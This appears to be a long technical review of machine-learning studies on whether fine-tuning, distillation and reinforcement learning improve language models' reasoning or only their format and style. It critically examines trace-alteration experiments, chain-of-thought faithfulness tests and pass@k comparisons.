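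### Missing answer lines in a Greek benchmark

A program can count some format errors more reliably than a language model can. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained several models to write their reasoning traces in Greek. In each test prompt, they instructed the model to give its answer on a final line in a set form. The scoring program recorded how often that line was missing and, in those cases, searched the rest of the response for an answer.

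OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 56.2 after the Greek training, and 70.2% of its responses lacked the answer line. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the low score almost entirely to format. Of the mathematics responses that contained the line, 92.2% were correct, compared with 74.6% of all mathematics responses. But the model may have been more likely to include the line on easy questions, so this comparison could exaggerate the effect of format.

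Their repair of the model is a better test. They added a few examples that taught only the answer line and reran the benchmark.

| Task | Answer line missing, before → after repair | Accuracy, before → after repair | Accuracy before Greek training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34.9% → 17.2% | 74.6% → 78.6% | 90.7% |
| Common sense | 83.5% → 25.7% | 53.7% → 53.3% | 63.2% |
| Logic | 77.4% → 50.9% | 25.2% → 26.5% | 32.2% |

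On the common-sense questions, the repair restored most of the missing lines, but accuracy did not change. If many correct answers had gone uncounted because of the missing lines, accuracy should have risen. The backup search was probably finding most of those answers already. Format explains some of the loss in mathematics, but much less of the overall loss than the paper suggests.

They also found that one model seemed to reason worse in Greek, scoring 17.5 points lower on Greek questions than on English ones. When they kept the questions and the answer language the same and varied only the language of the trace, Greek traces scored 1.4 points higher, a difference well within chance. They attribute the original gap to an easier mix of questions in the English set, so the control removed a difference in question difficulty as well as any difference in format.

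A control for format alone produced a smaller reversal. All 12 fine-tuned versions had scored lower than the original model on common sense, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When the models were told to reply with a single letter, the deficit on the same 300 questions became a gain of 1.7 points. But the same instruction lowered the original model's score on the logic test to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. A model that must reply with one letter can't write out its working, so a control meant to remove the effect of format can also remove reasoning.

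Even the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and some starting values, changed both scores and formatting. Three training runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and their responses left out the answer line 10%, 41% and 3% of the time. A team that had done only the second run might have reported a loss of reasoning ability.

### Measuring the change in bits

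Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the vague words in the hypothesis with a quantity. They define the complexity of a task T at score δ, given a model's weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here P is a program, len(P) is its length in bits, and P_θ is the program running with access to the model. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that gets the model to the required score. The program might add a prompt, attach a small set of extra weights, or contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering. Standard software libraries don't count towards its length. The researchers measure prompts and training examples after compressing them with the model, so text that the model predicts well adds few bits.

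On this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one once a pre-trained model is available. Experiments can only put an upper bound on the complexity. A working program proves that the complexity is no greater than the program's length, but no general method can find the shortest program, and failing to find a shorter one doesn't prove that none exists.

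The upper bounds are low. Without adaptation, the study's three pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program, about 275 times as long, raised it to 78.4%.

Some pre-trained models required far larger programs. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%. After its developers' later training, the same model could reach 82.8%, and lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes strong performance possible and that after later training, a short program is enough to reach it.

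The 6.2 gigabytes may be a very loose bound. It is about the size of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, so the program probably contained a complete retrained copy of the model. The paper gives the size of its GSM8K training set as about 3 × 10⁷ bits, or under 4 megabytes. A program that stored this data and repeated the training should in principle be over a thousand times shorter, provided it reproduced the same weights. The later training had also included GSM8K's training problems, as the paper acknowledges, so practice on the task may explain part of the fall in complexity.

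Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that their own definition includes the target score. A short program may reach a good score while a better score needs far more information, so accuracy can keep rising with more examples without refuting the hypothesis. This reconciles the two sets of results, but the paper sets no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score, so it is hard to say what result would count against the hypothesis.

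### Few bits do not mean only style

Some researchers infer from the small amount of training that the model learned only a format. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples matched o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It concludes that the training "teaches the model to format its existing reasoning ability". Li and Liu are more cautious, noting that good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own.

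The inference fails because a short instruction can change either a model's reasoning or its style. "Remove the rotten bulbs from each box before you multiply" takes fewer than 500 bits even without compression, and it could change a model's answer from 37 to 25 by changing the order of its calculations. "Answer in the manner of a ship's captain" is about as short and changes only the register. If a model already has a million procedures, selecting one takes only 20 bits.

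A short message can contain an entire procedure that the recipient lacked. The Python line `while b: a, b = b, a % b` finds the greatest common divisor of any two positive whole numbers in 24 characters, or 192 bits. Conversely, a change of style can need a lot of information. Teaching a model to replace 10,000 ordinary words with random five-letter ones, which involves no inference, would take about 235,000 bits, over fifty times the length of the program that brought Olmo3 32B to 72.2%.

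A user therefore can't tell from the number of bits which kind of change took place. The 545-byte program may have led Olmo3 to work in steps, to state its answer where the scorer could find it, or both. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not count format errors separately. Labelling the wrong answers before and after, as Raghavendra and colleagues did, would help show how much of the gain came from each.

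Training can make more than a superficial change even when the model already contains the relevant information. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their further-trained versions on judging whether statements were true, including negated ones such as "Paris is not in France". A simple classifier trained on the models' activations (the numbers a network computes while processing text) could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, and later training fixed this. Laubrock swapped parts of the networks from before and after training and traced the improvement to the middle layers, well before the stage that produces the output. The hypothesis is right that the information came from pre-training in this case, but later training changed how the model used it, which is more than a choice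 of format.

### Eight examples with wrong sums

Teaching a format can also affect how much a model gains from later training. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, fine-tuned a base model with 1 billion parameters on eight three-line examples. Each was laid out like a worked solution but contained a wrong sum, such as 655 + 115 = 26. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K, rewarding correct answers. The model solved 69.3% of test problems in at least one of two attempts, compared with 35.0% after reinforcement learning alone and 60.7% when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on GSM8K's correct solutions.

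The benefit more likely came from the examples' layout, since the wrong sums can't have taught the model to add. Without any examples, the model wrote badly formatted traces even after reinforcement learning, and a checker can reward a correct answer only if it can find one. There is also no good reason to think the wrong sums worked better than correct ones. Eight examples with correct sums led to 60.9%, but with 64 or fewer examples, sometimes one kind did better and sometimes the other, and differences between training runs could account for much of the gap.

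## Training on reasoning text whose content has been altered

Misra and colleagues put wrong sums into eight short examples. Other researchers have altered thousands of long reasoning traces, trained a model on each version, and compared the results with training on the originals. If accuracy does not fall when a feature is removed from the traces, the model didn't need that feature. This inference is reliable only if the alteration removes that feature and leaves the rest in place.

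### Template traces and wrong final answers

Philip Lippmann and Jie Yang tried this in *Style Over Substance* (2025), a different paper from the study of judges with the same main title. They collected traces from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and counted the phrases that mark a turn in the argument, such as "Actually" and "Therefore". They then prompted GPT-4o to solve problems using the same kinds of phrase and the same stages, including a checking stage. The two sets of traces look much alike. R1's average 2,521 tokens and 93 marker phrases, and GPT-4o's average 2,101 tokens and 89 marker phrases.

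Lippmann and Yang fine-tuned three models that had already had some training as assistants on 18,242 traces of each kind. They also made one set that paired the template traces with wrong final answers and another that contained only questions and correct answers. The scores below come from the first version of the paper, from April 2025, which they have since revised twice. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems. AIME 2024, a harder competition, has only 30 problems, so each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points.

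| Training text | Llama 3.2 3B, MATH500 | Ministral 8B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-32B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 | 16.7 (5 of 30) |
| R1 traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 | 53.3 (16) |
| Template traces | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 | 46.7 (14) |
| Template traces, wrong final answer | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 | 26.7 (8) |
| Answers only | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 | 20.0 (6) |

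On MATH500, training on the template traces gave the two smaller models 87% and 95% of the gain they got from R1's traces, but gave Qwen2.5-32B 54% of its gain. On AIME, the difference between 16 and 14 problems could easily be due to chance. Lippmann and Yang conclude that distilled reasoning relies significantly on surface patterns.

But GPT-4o's traces also contained substantial mathematics. The researchers allowed up to five attempts per question and kept only traces that reached the right answer, so the student models were trained on 18,242 successful solutions written in R1's style. No dataset had R1's phrases without the mathematics, or the same mathematics in a plain style.

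The set with wrong answers changes too little to serve as the missing control. For each question, a smaller model supplied a wrong answer in the same format as the right one, such as 9.11 instead of 9.9. For the bulb problem, such a trace would subtract 3 from 8, multiply 5 by 5, check the result, and then end with the answer 27. If the answer takes up five tokens, the change affects about 0.2% of an average trace. Lippmann and Yang acknowledge that the working is correct up to the answer and say they do not claim that style alone improves reasoning, although their title makes a stronger claim.

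Even this small change lowered Llama's score on MATH500 from 64.2 to 48.2. Perhaps the model learned to give a final answer different from the one its working reached. If so, its working could be as good as before, and comparing the last calculated value with the stated answer would reveal the mismatch.

With the template prompt, GPT-4o, the teacher model, solved 5 of the 30 AIME problems. Qwen2.5-32B also solved 5 before training, but it solved 14 after training on GPT-4o's traces. Qwen can hardly have copied from GPT-4o an ability to solve problems that GPT-4o usually fails, so the training probably elicited an ability Qwen already had.

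### Spoiling the steps or their order

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered the reasoning steps in 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each altered version. Some alterations corrupted the content of the steps. Others deleted steps, shuffled them or replaced them with steps from other problems, without changing the text within each step.

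| Alteration to the traces | MATH500 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.8 | 54.2 |
| Unaltered traces | 89.2 | 66.3 |
| Traces that reached wrong answers | 88.6 | 63.1 |
| All hesitation words removed | 86.6 | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 85.6 | 62.0 |
| 100% of digits randomised | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 79.2 | 49.5 |
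| All steps replaced with other problems' steps | 77.0 | 44.5 |

The paper gives the untrained model's average as 56.7, but the model's four scores average 54.2. Small differences between the averages mean little, because one of the four tests has only 30 problems and another has only 40. For example, removing a fifth of the hesitation words led to a lower average (62.3) than removing all of them. Putting the steps out of order had too large an effect to dismiss for that reason.

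The hesitation words themselves turn out to matter little. Without "wait", "but" and the like in its training text, the model still made about 72% of the usual gain. The model trained on shuffled steps, by contrast, used more of these words than the model trained on intact traces. Over 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider, and its average was barely above the untrained model's. After the researchers deleted two thirds of the steps, the trained model used 45 times as many hesitation words as the untrained one and wrote nine times as much, with no gain in average accuracy. A model can therefore learn the register without the benefit, and get most of the benefit without the most conspicuous part of the register. (Researchers can also suppress hesitation words inside a trained network, which is a different test.)

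Shuffling may also have harmed the model by teaching it to begin in the middle of an argument, which could explain why it scored three points below the untrained model on MATH500. The experiment shows that disordered traces are poor training data. It is weaker evidence that the order of the steps was the main thing a model learned from intact traces.

A model can still learn correct arithmetic when each digit in its training text has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random one, because the correct digits remain the most common. The right digit appears 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus 7% replaced by itself), and each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. The equation 8 − 3 = 5 stays intact in about 5% of cases, while any particular version with one wrong digit appears in about 1%. At 100% replacement, every digit is equally likely, so the model can't learn arithmetic from the numbers,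 and accuracy collapses. The result at 70% therefore shows that the model tolerates noise in the content, not that the content is unimportant.

Li and colleagues summarise their findings as "structure, not content, is what matters". By structure they mean whether each step follows from earlier ones and whether corrections refer to something that needed correcting. Most people would count that as part of reasoning, so the study is evidence that training changed more than the model's style.

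The two studies also report very different MATH500 scores for what seems to be the same starting model, Qwen2.5-32B. It scored 76.8 before training in one study and 84.8 in the other, and this 8-point difference is larger than the 6.6 points it gained from training on template traces. If the lower score is partly due to how the model was prompted or how its answers were extracted, some of the gain that Lippmann and Yang measured could come from better formatting.

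### Why wrong answers can still teach

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, ran a larger test of traces with wrong answers. They had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, sorted the attempts into 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong, and trained several models on each set. On mathematics tests, training on the wrong attempts produced 94.7% of the gain that training on the right ones did. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each test problem, so their figures are steadier than those of the earlier studies.

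Recall can't easily explain this result. Yu, Liang and colleagues also tested the models on the training problems, for which one training set contained only wrong answers. Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 13.1% to 34.6% after training on that set, and to 36.4% after training on the correct attempts instead. If the model had memorised the training text, the wrong attempts should have lowered its score. The researchers also trained models only on problems the models could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts, and the models still improved on other tests. This fits elicitation well, because such problems contain little that is new to the model.

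The paper's behavioural hypothesis is that the student mainly learns to break problems down, link steps and keep a derivation going. As in the study by Li and colleagues, these are habits of reasoning as much as of style. A wrong answer is also weak evidence that a trace contains no good reasoning. An attempt at the bulb problem that writes 5 × 5 = 24 still uses the right method, because it removes the rotten bulbs from each box before multiplying. An attempt that ends in 37 makes the usual mistake. The paper groups both kinds together as wrong answers, so we can't tell from the totals how useful each kind was.

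Correct and incorrect traces also differ in difficulty, since hard problems produce more wrong attempts. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, while one trained on only the 421 traces with correct answers scored 43.3%. But filtering removed more than half of the training set, mostly long attempts at hard problems, so the unfiltered set's advantage may have nothing to do with tolerance for errors.

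Another explanation is that a model learns most easily from text like its own. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that machine-written traces with wrong answers could train a model better than correct solutions written by people, and attributes this partly to how close the traces are to what the model would have written. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the shorter solutions supplied with a public problem collection, and its MATH500 score fell from 84.8 to 70.4. Those solutions lacked the long style, but they may also have been less familiar to the model, which makes the drop harder to interpret.

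### Traces that belong to another problem

A more drastic alteration is to pair every problem with the trace for a different one. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, did this with small models trained from scratch on computer-generated school word problems. A program could check every step the models wrote, including whether it used the right quantities. In the bulb problem, for example, the checker would reject 5 × 5 = 25 if the step multiplied the number of boxes by itself instead of by the number of sound bulbs in a box, which is also 5.

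The training problems needed up to 15 operations. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, and a model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| 10% shuffling of tokens | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
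| 30% shuffling of tokens | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |

The model trained on other problems' traces never wrote a valid trace, but it solved almost every problem of up to four operations and only 30% of those with eleven. The generator has more than 90 trillion solution templates, so it is very unlikely that the model was looking answers up. It must have worked out the short problems inside the network while writing irrelevant text, and failed when a problem needed more steps than it could do that way.

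Training on slightly shuffled traces didn't lead the model to produce valid traces either, but accuracy stayed the same, even on problems longer than any in training. The obvious explanation is that a slightly shuffled trace still contains most of the intermediate results, which a network can use even when a strict checker rejects the sentence containing them.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports on small models trained to find paths through mazes. Accuracy fell when a small share of the training examples were paired with another maze's trace, then rose again as the share grew. When every trace was swapped, accuracy matched or exceeded that of the model trained on correct traces. The paper suggests that the consistency of the traces affects accuracy more than their meaning does. *Position* (2025), which argues against describing such text as thinking, adds that later reinforcement learning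 raised these models' accuracy while their traces stayed almost entirely invalid.

These small models all started from random weights, so the traces could not have elicited earlier abilities. They show that a network can produce good answers alongside meaningless reasoning steps, but not how often large pre-trained models do so.

### When a habit of style does useful work

Some stylistic habits, such as writing "8 − 3 = 5" on its own line, change what a model computes. A network performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so a model that habitually writes "let me check that" gets more computation and another chance to detect a mistake. In the study by Li and colleagues, training on long traces increased the average response length on AIME from 825 tokens to 15,902, while accuracy rose from 16.7% to 40.0%. Length alone is not enough, because training on the similarly long traces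 filled with steps from other problems made the model worse.

A simple calculation shows when checking helps. Suppose a model gets a fraction p of its first attempts right. It then checks its answer and starts again after a fraction d of its wrong answers and a fraction f of its right ones. If a fresh attempt succeeds as often as the first, the share of right answers rises by

p(1 − p)(d − f)

With p = 0.3 on the bulb problem, a model that catches half its wrong answers (d = 0.5) and abandons 5% of its right ones (f = 0.05) gains about 9 percentage points in accuracy. A model that writes "Wait" and starts over equally often whether its answer is right or wrong has d = f and gains nothing, though the phrase can be identical in both models. The habit's usefulness depends on d − f, the model's ability to tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Researchers could measure that difference before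 and after training.

So researchers can learn little from counting phrases. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a distilled model used logical connectives and human-sounding hesitations about as often as R1, its teacher. We would expect this whether or not the distilled model had become better at checking its work. Lippmann and Yang counted phrases in R1's traces and found mostly the "Therefore" type, about 68 per trace, and a "therefore" often accompanies an actual inference.

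Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira (2025), in *Cognitive Flow*, compared models by what they do in a reasoning trace rather than by the words they use. A language model labelled each step as calculating, verifying and so on, and the researchers measured how often one activity followed another. On high-school problems, the patterns in three models distilled from R1 closely matched R1's, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. On elementary problems, the similarities fell to between 0.80 and 0.83, and the distilled models spent about 20% fewer tokens on verification. QwQ-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning rather than distilled from R1, still scored 0.96.

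Matos and colleagues conclude that distillation "struggles with simpler problems", but they measured resemblance to the teacher rather than accuracy, and the teacher may be a bad example on easy problems. In a trace that Lippmann and Yang reprint, R1 has to find half of half of 16. It gets 4 at once, then confirms the answer using fractions, equations and a count of the remaining balls. A student that stops sooner may lose no accuracy, because in the formula above the gain from checking shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1.

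It would be more worrying if students didn't adjust their effort to a problem's difficulty. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* reports that teacher models put more effort into problems that people find harder, with a correlation of 0.64, and that distilled students copy the length of the traces but lose much of this relationship. Some students may keep it, since the one Li and colleagues trained wrote four times as much on AIME as on the easier MATH500.

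### Altering a trace after the model has written it

Researchers can also alter the trace a trained model has written, rather than the training text, then ask for the answer again and see whether it differs. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared models before and after fine-tuning with three such tests. They cut the trace short after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps, replaced the later steps with filler such as "(...)", or had another model paraphrase those later steps.

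Lobo and colleagues cut steps from a model's reasoning or replace them with filler, and if the answer stays the same, they infer that the missing steps had little influence. Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept its answer more often in both tests after fine-tuning on medical or common-sense questions, so its answers apparently depended less on its written reasoning. Fine-tuning made little difference to the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

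The training data makes the result for Llama less surprising. Except for the GSM8K mathematics problems, the examples gave answers without working, so the model was mostly trained to answer directly. Its traces also sometimes deteriorated badly. In one medical example, it repeated nearly the same sentence about pain and blurry vision at step after step. Cutting such a trace in half removes no information, so it should not change the answer. The study is therefore weak evidence about distillation on full traces.

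The paraphrase test is hard to interpret because a model that ignored the trace completely would also give the same answer after the trace was paraphrased, whereas Lobo and colleagues treat an unchanged answer as a sign that the model follows the logic of the trace and not its exact wording.

### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models by deleting single sentences from their reasoning traces. Necessity is the share of deletions that change the answer, and sufficiency is the share of sentences that produce the same answer on their own. They count high necessity with low sufficiency as genuine reasoning, and low necessity as rigidity or decoration. By this measure, most general-purpose models' traces were decorative. GPT-5.4's necessity was 0.1% on judging whether film reviews are positive and 8.8% on school mathematics,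 while the reasoning model o4-mini scored about 88% on both. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

These figures are questionable. The prompts for the deletion test repeat the original question, so a capable model can solve the problem again. The sufficiency test tells the model to rely only on one sentence, but its prompt also includes the full film review, so a model that reaches the same verdict may be relying on the review instead.

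Errors in the scoring program can also create the effect it is supposed to measure. An early version misread Claude's answers on a news-sorting task and gave a necessity of 73%, which fell to 3.5% after a correction. Similar errors may remain elsewhere. The film-review task has two possible answers, so a model guessing at random would match its original answer about half the time, but o4-mini's sufficiency score was 1.6%. This suggests that the program often received no answer it could read. If so, unreadable answers could also count as changed answers in the deletion test and push necessity up. Kimi-K2.5 scored between 0% and 3% on the same task when told to answer without working. Missing or unreadable answers are again a more likely explanation than an inability to manage without a trace, which Basu and Chakraborty take the result to prove.

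High necessity also often coincided with low accuracy. Nemotron-Ultra had a necessity of 73% on medical questions and got 26% of them right. A model that is unsure of its answer may change it after almost any disturbance, which makes its reasoning look influential.

The study compared different products rather than the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and the products' makers do not always disclose how they trained them. Grok-4's reasoning mode was classified as not trained this way because of its behaviour in the test, so its low score is not evidence about training. Basu and Chakraborty also cite work by Han and colleagues in which standard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made traces 10 to 14 points less faithful.

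### Inference that does not depend on the written steps

Even a perfect deletion test could miss good reasoning, because a trace can contain more than one route to the answer. Suppose a model solves the bulb problem as 5 × (8 − 3) = 25 and then checks it as 40 − 15 = 25. If either calculation is deleted, the other still gives 25, so each has a necessity of zero even though both are valid. The test can therefore penalise a model for checking its work.

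Basu and Chakraborty reject this objection. They argue that if a trace contains k independent routes, necessity can be at most 1/k, so a necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes, which they consider absurd. This gets the inequality backwards, because if necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1 divided by the necessity. A necessity of 0.1% therefore allows up to 1,000 routes, and two would be enough.

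Inference can also happen without appearing in the trace. The small model that Puduppully and colleagues trained on swapped traces solved new four-step problems while writing about unrelated quantities. Its text didn't show how it reached the answer, but its accuracy shows that some computation tracked the problem. A large model may similarly solve the bulb problem before writing anything, then write out the steps because its training taught it to. In that case the model did reason, but the written steps are mostly style, in the sense that the answer doesn't depend on them.

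Dependence on the trace does not prove inference. A model that copied the last number in the text it received would change its answer whenever someone changed that number, but it would do no mathematics. A correct answer also does not guarantee that the steps before it are sound. On the hardest problems in the study by Puduppully and colleagues, 31.6% of the correct answers from the model trained on correct traces came with invalid traces. More than half of those invalid traces had correct arithmetic and the right layout but used the wrong quantities.

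## Reinforcement learning and the answers a base model already reaches

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts. A single training step can reward only what the model has just produced, but many steps can change the model a great deal. Researchers disagree about whether this training does more than make a base model's occasional successes frequent. If that is all it does, the base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts.

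### Success over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256. A trained model that succeeds in 60% of attempts is thirty times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but over 256 attempts the two models are almost equally likely to succeed at least once.

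In practice nobody knows p. Researchers sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain only wrong ones. If a model gets the bulb problem right in 3 of 10 samples, there are 45 possible pairs of answers, and 21 of them contain two wrong answers. Its pass@2 is therefore 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

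A benchmark score is an average over all the problems, and the base model's average can overtake the trained model's when both get more attempts per problem. Suppose a base model succeeds in 2% of attempts at each of 100 problems. After training, it succeeds in 90% of attempts at 80 of them and never at the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 2% and the trained model 72%. If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the trained model can never score above 80%, while the base model passes 80% at 80 attempts per problem.

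### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions trained with reinforcement learning. They used six benchmarks, allowing up to 128 attempts per problem on some and 1,024 on others. They made similar comparisons for programming and problems with images.

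The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 within 1,024 attempts, while the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On MATH500, the trained model solved about five problems that the base model had missed in 128 attempts, but the base model solved all of them within 1,024.

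Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model sample good solutions more efficiently without giving it new ways to reason, and that the base model's abilities limit what the trained model can do. They also conclude that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Their own training runs support the first conclusion better than the second. In those runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 similar ones and on MATH500.

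| Training steps | Similar problems, k = 1 | Similar problems, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the success rate on a single attempt had more than doubled on both tests, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts had barely changed, rising slightly on MATH500. The narrowing came with longer training. The researchers also tried five other reinforcement learning algorithms, and on MATH500 all five solved slightly more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did.

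Formatting probably explains part of the jump at k = 1. The researchers gave the base models no sample answers and report that the responses were often badly formatted or made no sense. A large k mostly removes this handicap, since one readable answer in 256 is enough.

Another possible explanation for the narrowing is that trained models give less varied answers. Yue and colleagues tested this by making the trained model's sampling more random until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model improved a little but still performed worse than the base model.

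They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎))

Here T is the number of tokens in the response, and the other symbols are defined as in the supervised fine-tuning formula. The trained model's responses were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own responses. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that the base model could already have written them.

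The main comparison covered only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model. Perplexity is also an average, so it can stay low even when one step is very improbable. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a perplexity of 1.11. If one decisive token has a probability of one in a million instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.13, although the base model would almost never take that step.

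Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from R1's traces, solved many more problems than its base model however many attempts both had. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can introduce reasoning patterns from the teacher. But the teacher's traces also contain facts and complete solutions, so the distilled model may have solved some of the extra problems through recall. The comparison also does not isolate the training method, because it used released models that different teams had trained on different problems.

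### Right answers with wrong working

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random has a 64% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a 30-problem test, it would reach the right answer to about 19 problems on average, as many as the trained 7B model did.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They removed the AIME problems the base model occasionally got right when it answered without any working, leaving 18 problems, and the curves looked much the same. They then read the traces for the hardest problems each model had solved. The working was sound in five of the base model's six clear cases and in four of the trained model's six. These numbers are small, but they don't suggest that the base model reached its answers by luck.

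Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. (This is a different group from the Wen and colleagues who studied human feedback.) The 2026 paper uses the same estimator, but c counts only attempts in which both the answer and the reasoning trace are correct. If a base model reaches the right answer on a problem four times in 1,024 attempts, each time through faulty reasoning, its ordinary pass@1,024 is 100% and its stricter score is zero.

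In one example, Qwen2.5-32B has to find a bound on the diagonal of a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model assumes that the rhombus is a square and puts the centre in the wrong place, but still arrives at the correct answer, 480.

The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as before. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data ended. The gap was much smaller on two easier benchmarks, and training didn't improve results on Minerva.

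DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, judged each trace three times. The researchers report results for traces that passed at least one check, most checks or all three. Repeated checks by the same model are not independent, because a model that tends to overlook a certain kind of error may overlook it every time. The share of bad traces that pass all three checks may therefore be higher than the 0.1% expected if each check wrongly accepted 10% of bad traces and the mistakes were independent.

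If the judge accepts bad traces, the gap would shrink, because the base model makes more lucky guesses, but if it rejects good ones, it could create a gap that isn't there. The judge's instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification among the errors to look for, so a base model that reasons correctly but tersely might be rejected for its style. Wen, Liu and colleagues checked for this by reading cases in which the base model had a few right answers but no approved trace. They agreed with the judge's objections, but acknowledge that its verdicts sometimes conflicted. A stronger check would have people grade a random sample of traces from each model and compare the judge's errors on the two.

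Their programming results avoid this problem, because a lucky guess is unlikely to pass a full set of tests. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a distilled model given further reinforcement learning, beat the model it started from at k up to 1,024 on most versions of LiveCodeBench. Another trained model, Skywork-OR1, gained its advantage entirely on medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had seen the base model catch up in programming too, but with other trained models. On mathematics, Skywork's training produced no clear advantage at large k, even when only traces with sound reasoning counted. Whether reinforcement learning enables a model to solve new problems therefore seems to depend on the training run and the subject.

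Wen, Liu and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that a correct reasoning trace ends in the right answer, and β the chance that a faulty one does. Their training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If 10% of traces are correct, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the average reward is 0.18. Correct traces score above that on average, and faulty ones score below it. Training therefore makes correct traces more common whenever α is greater than β.

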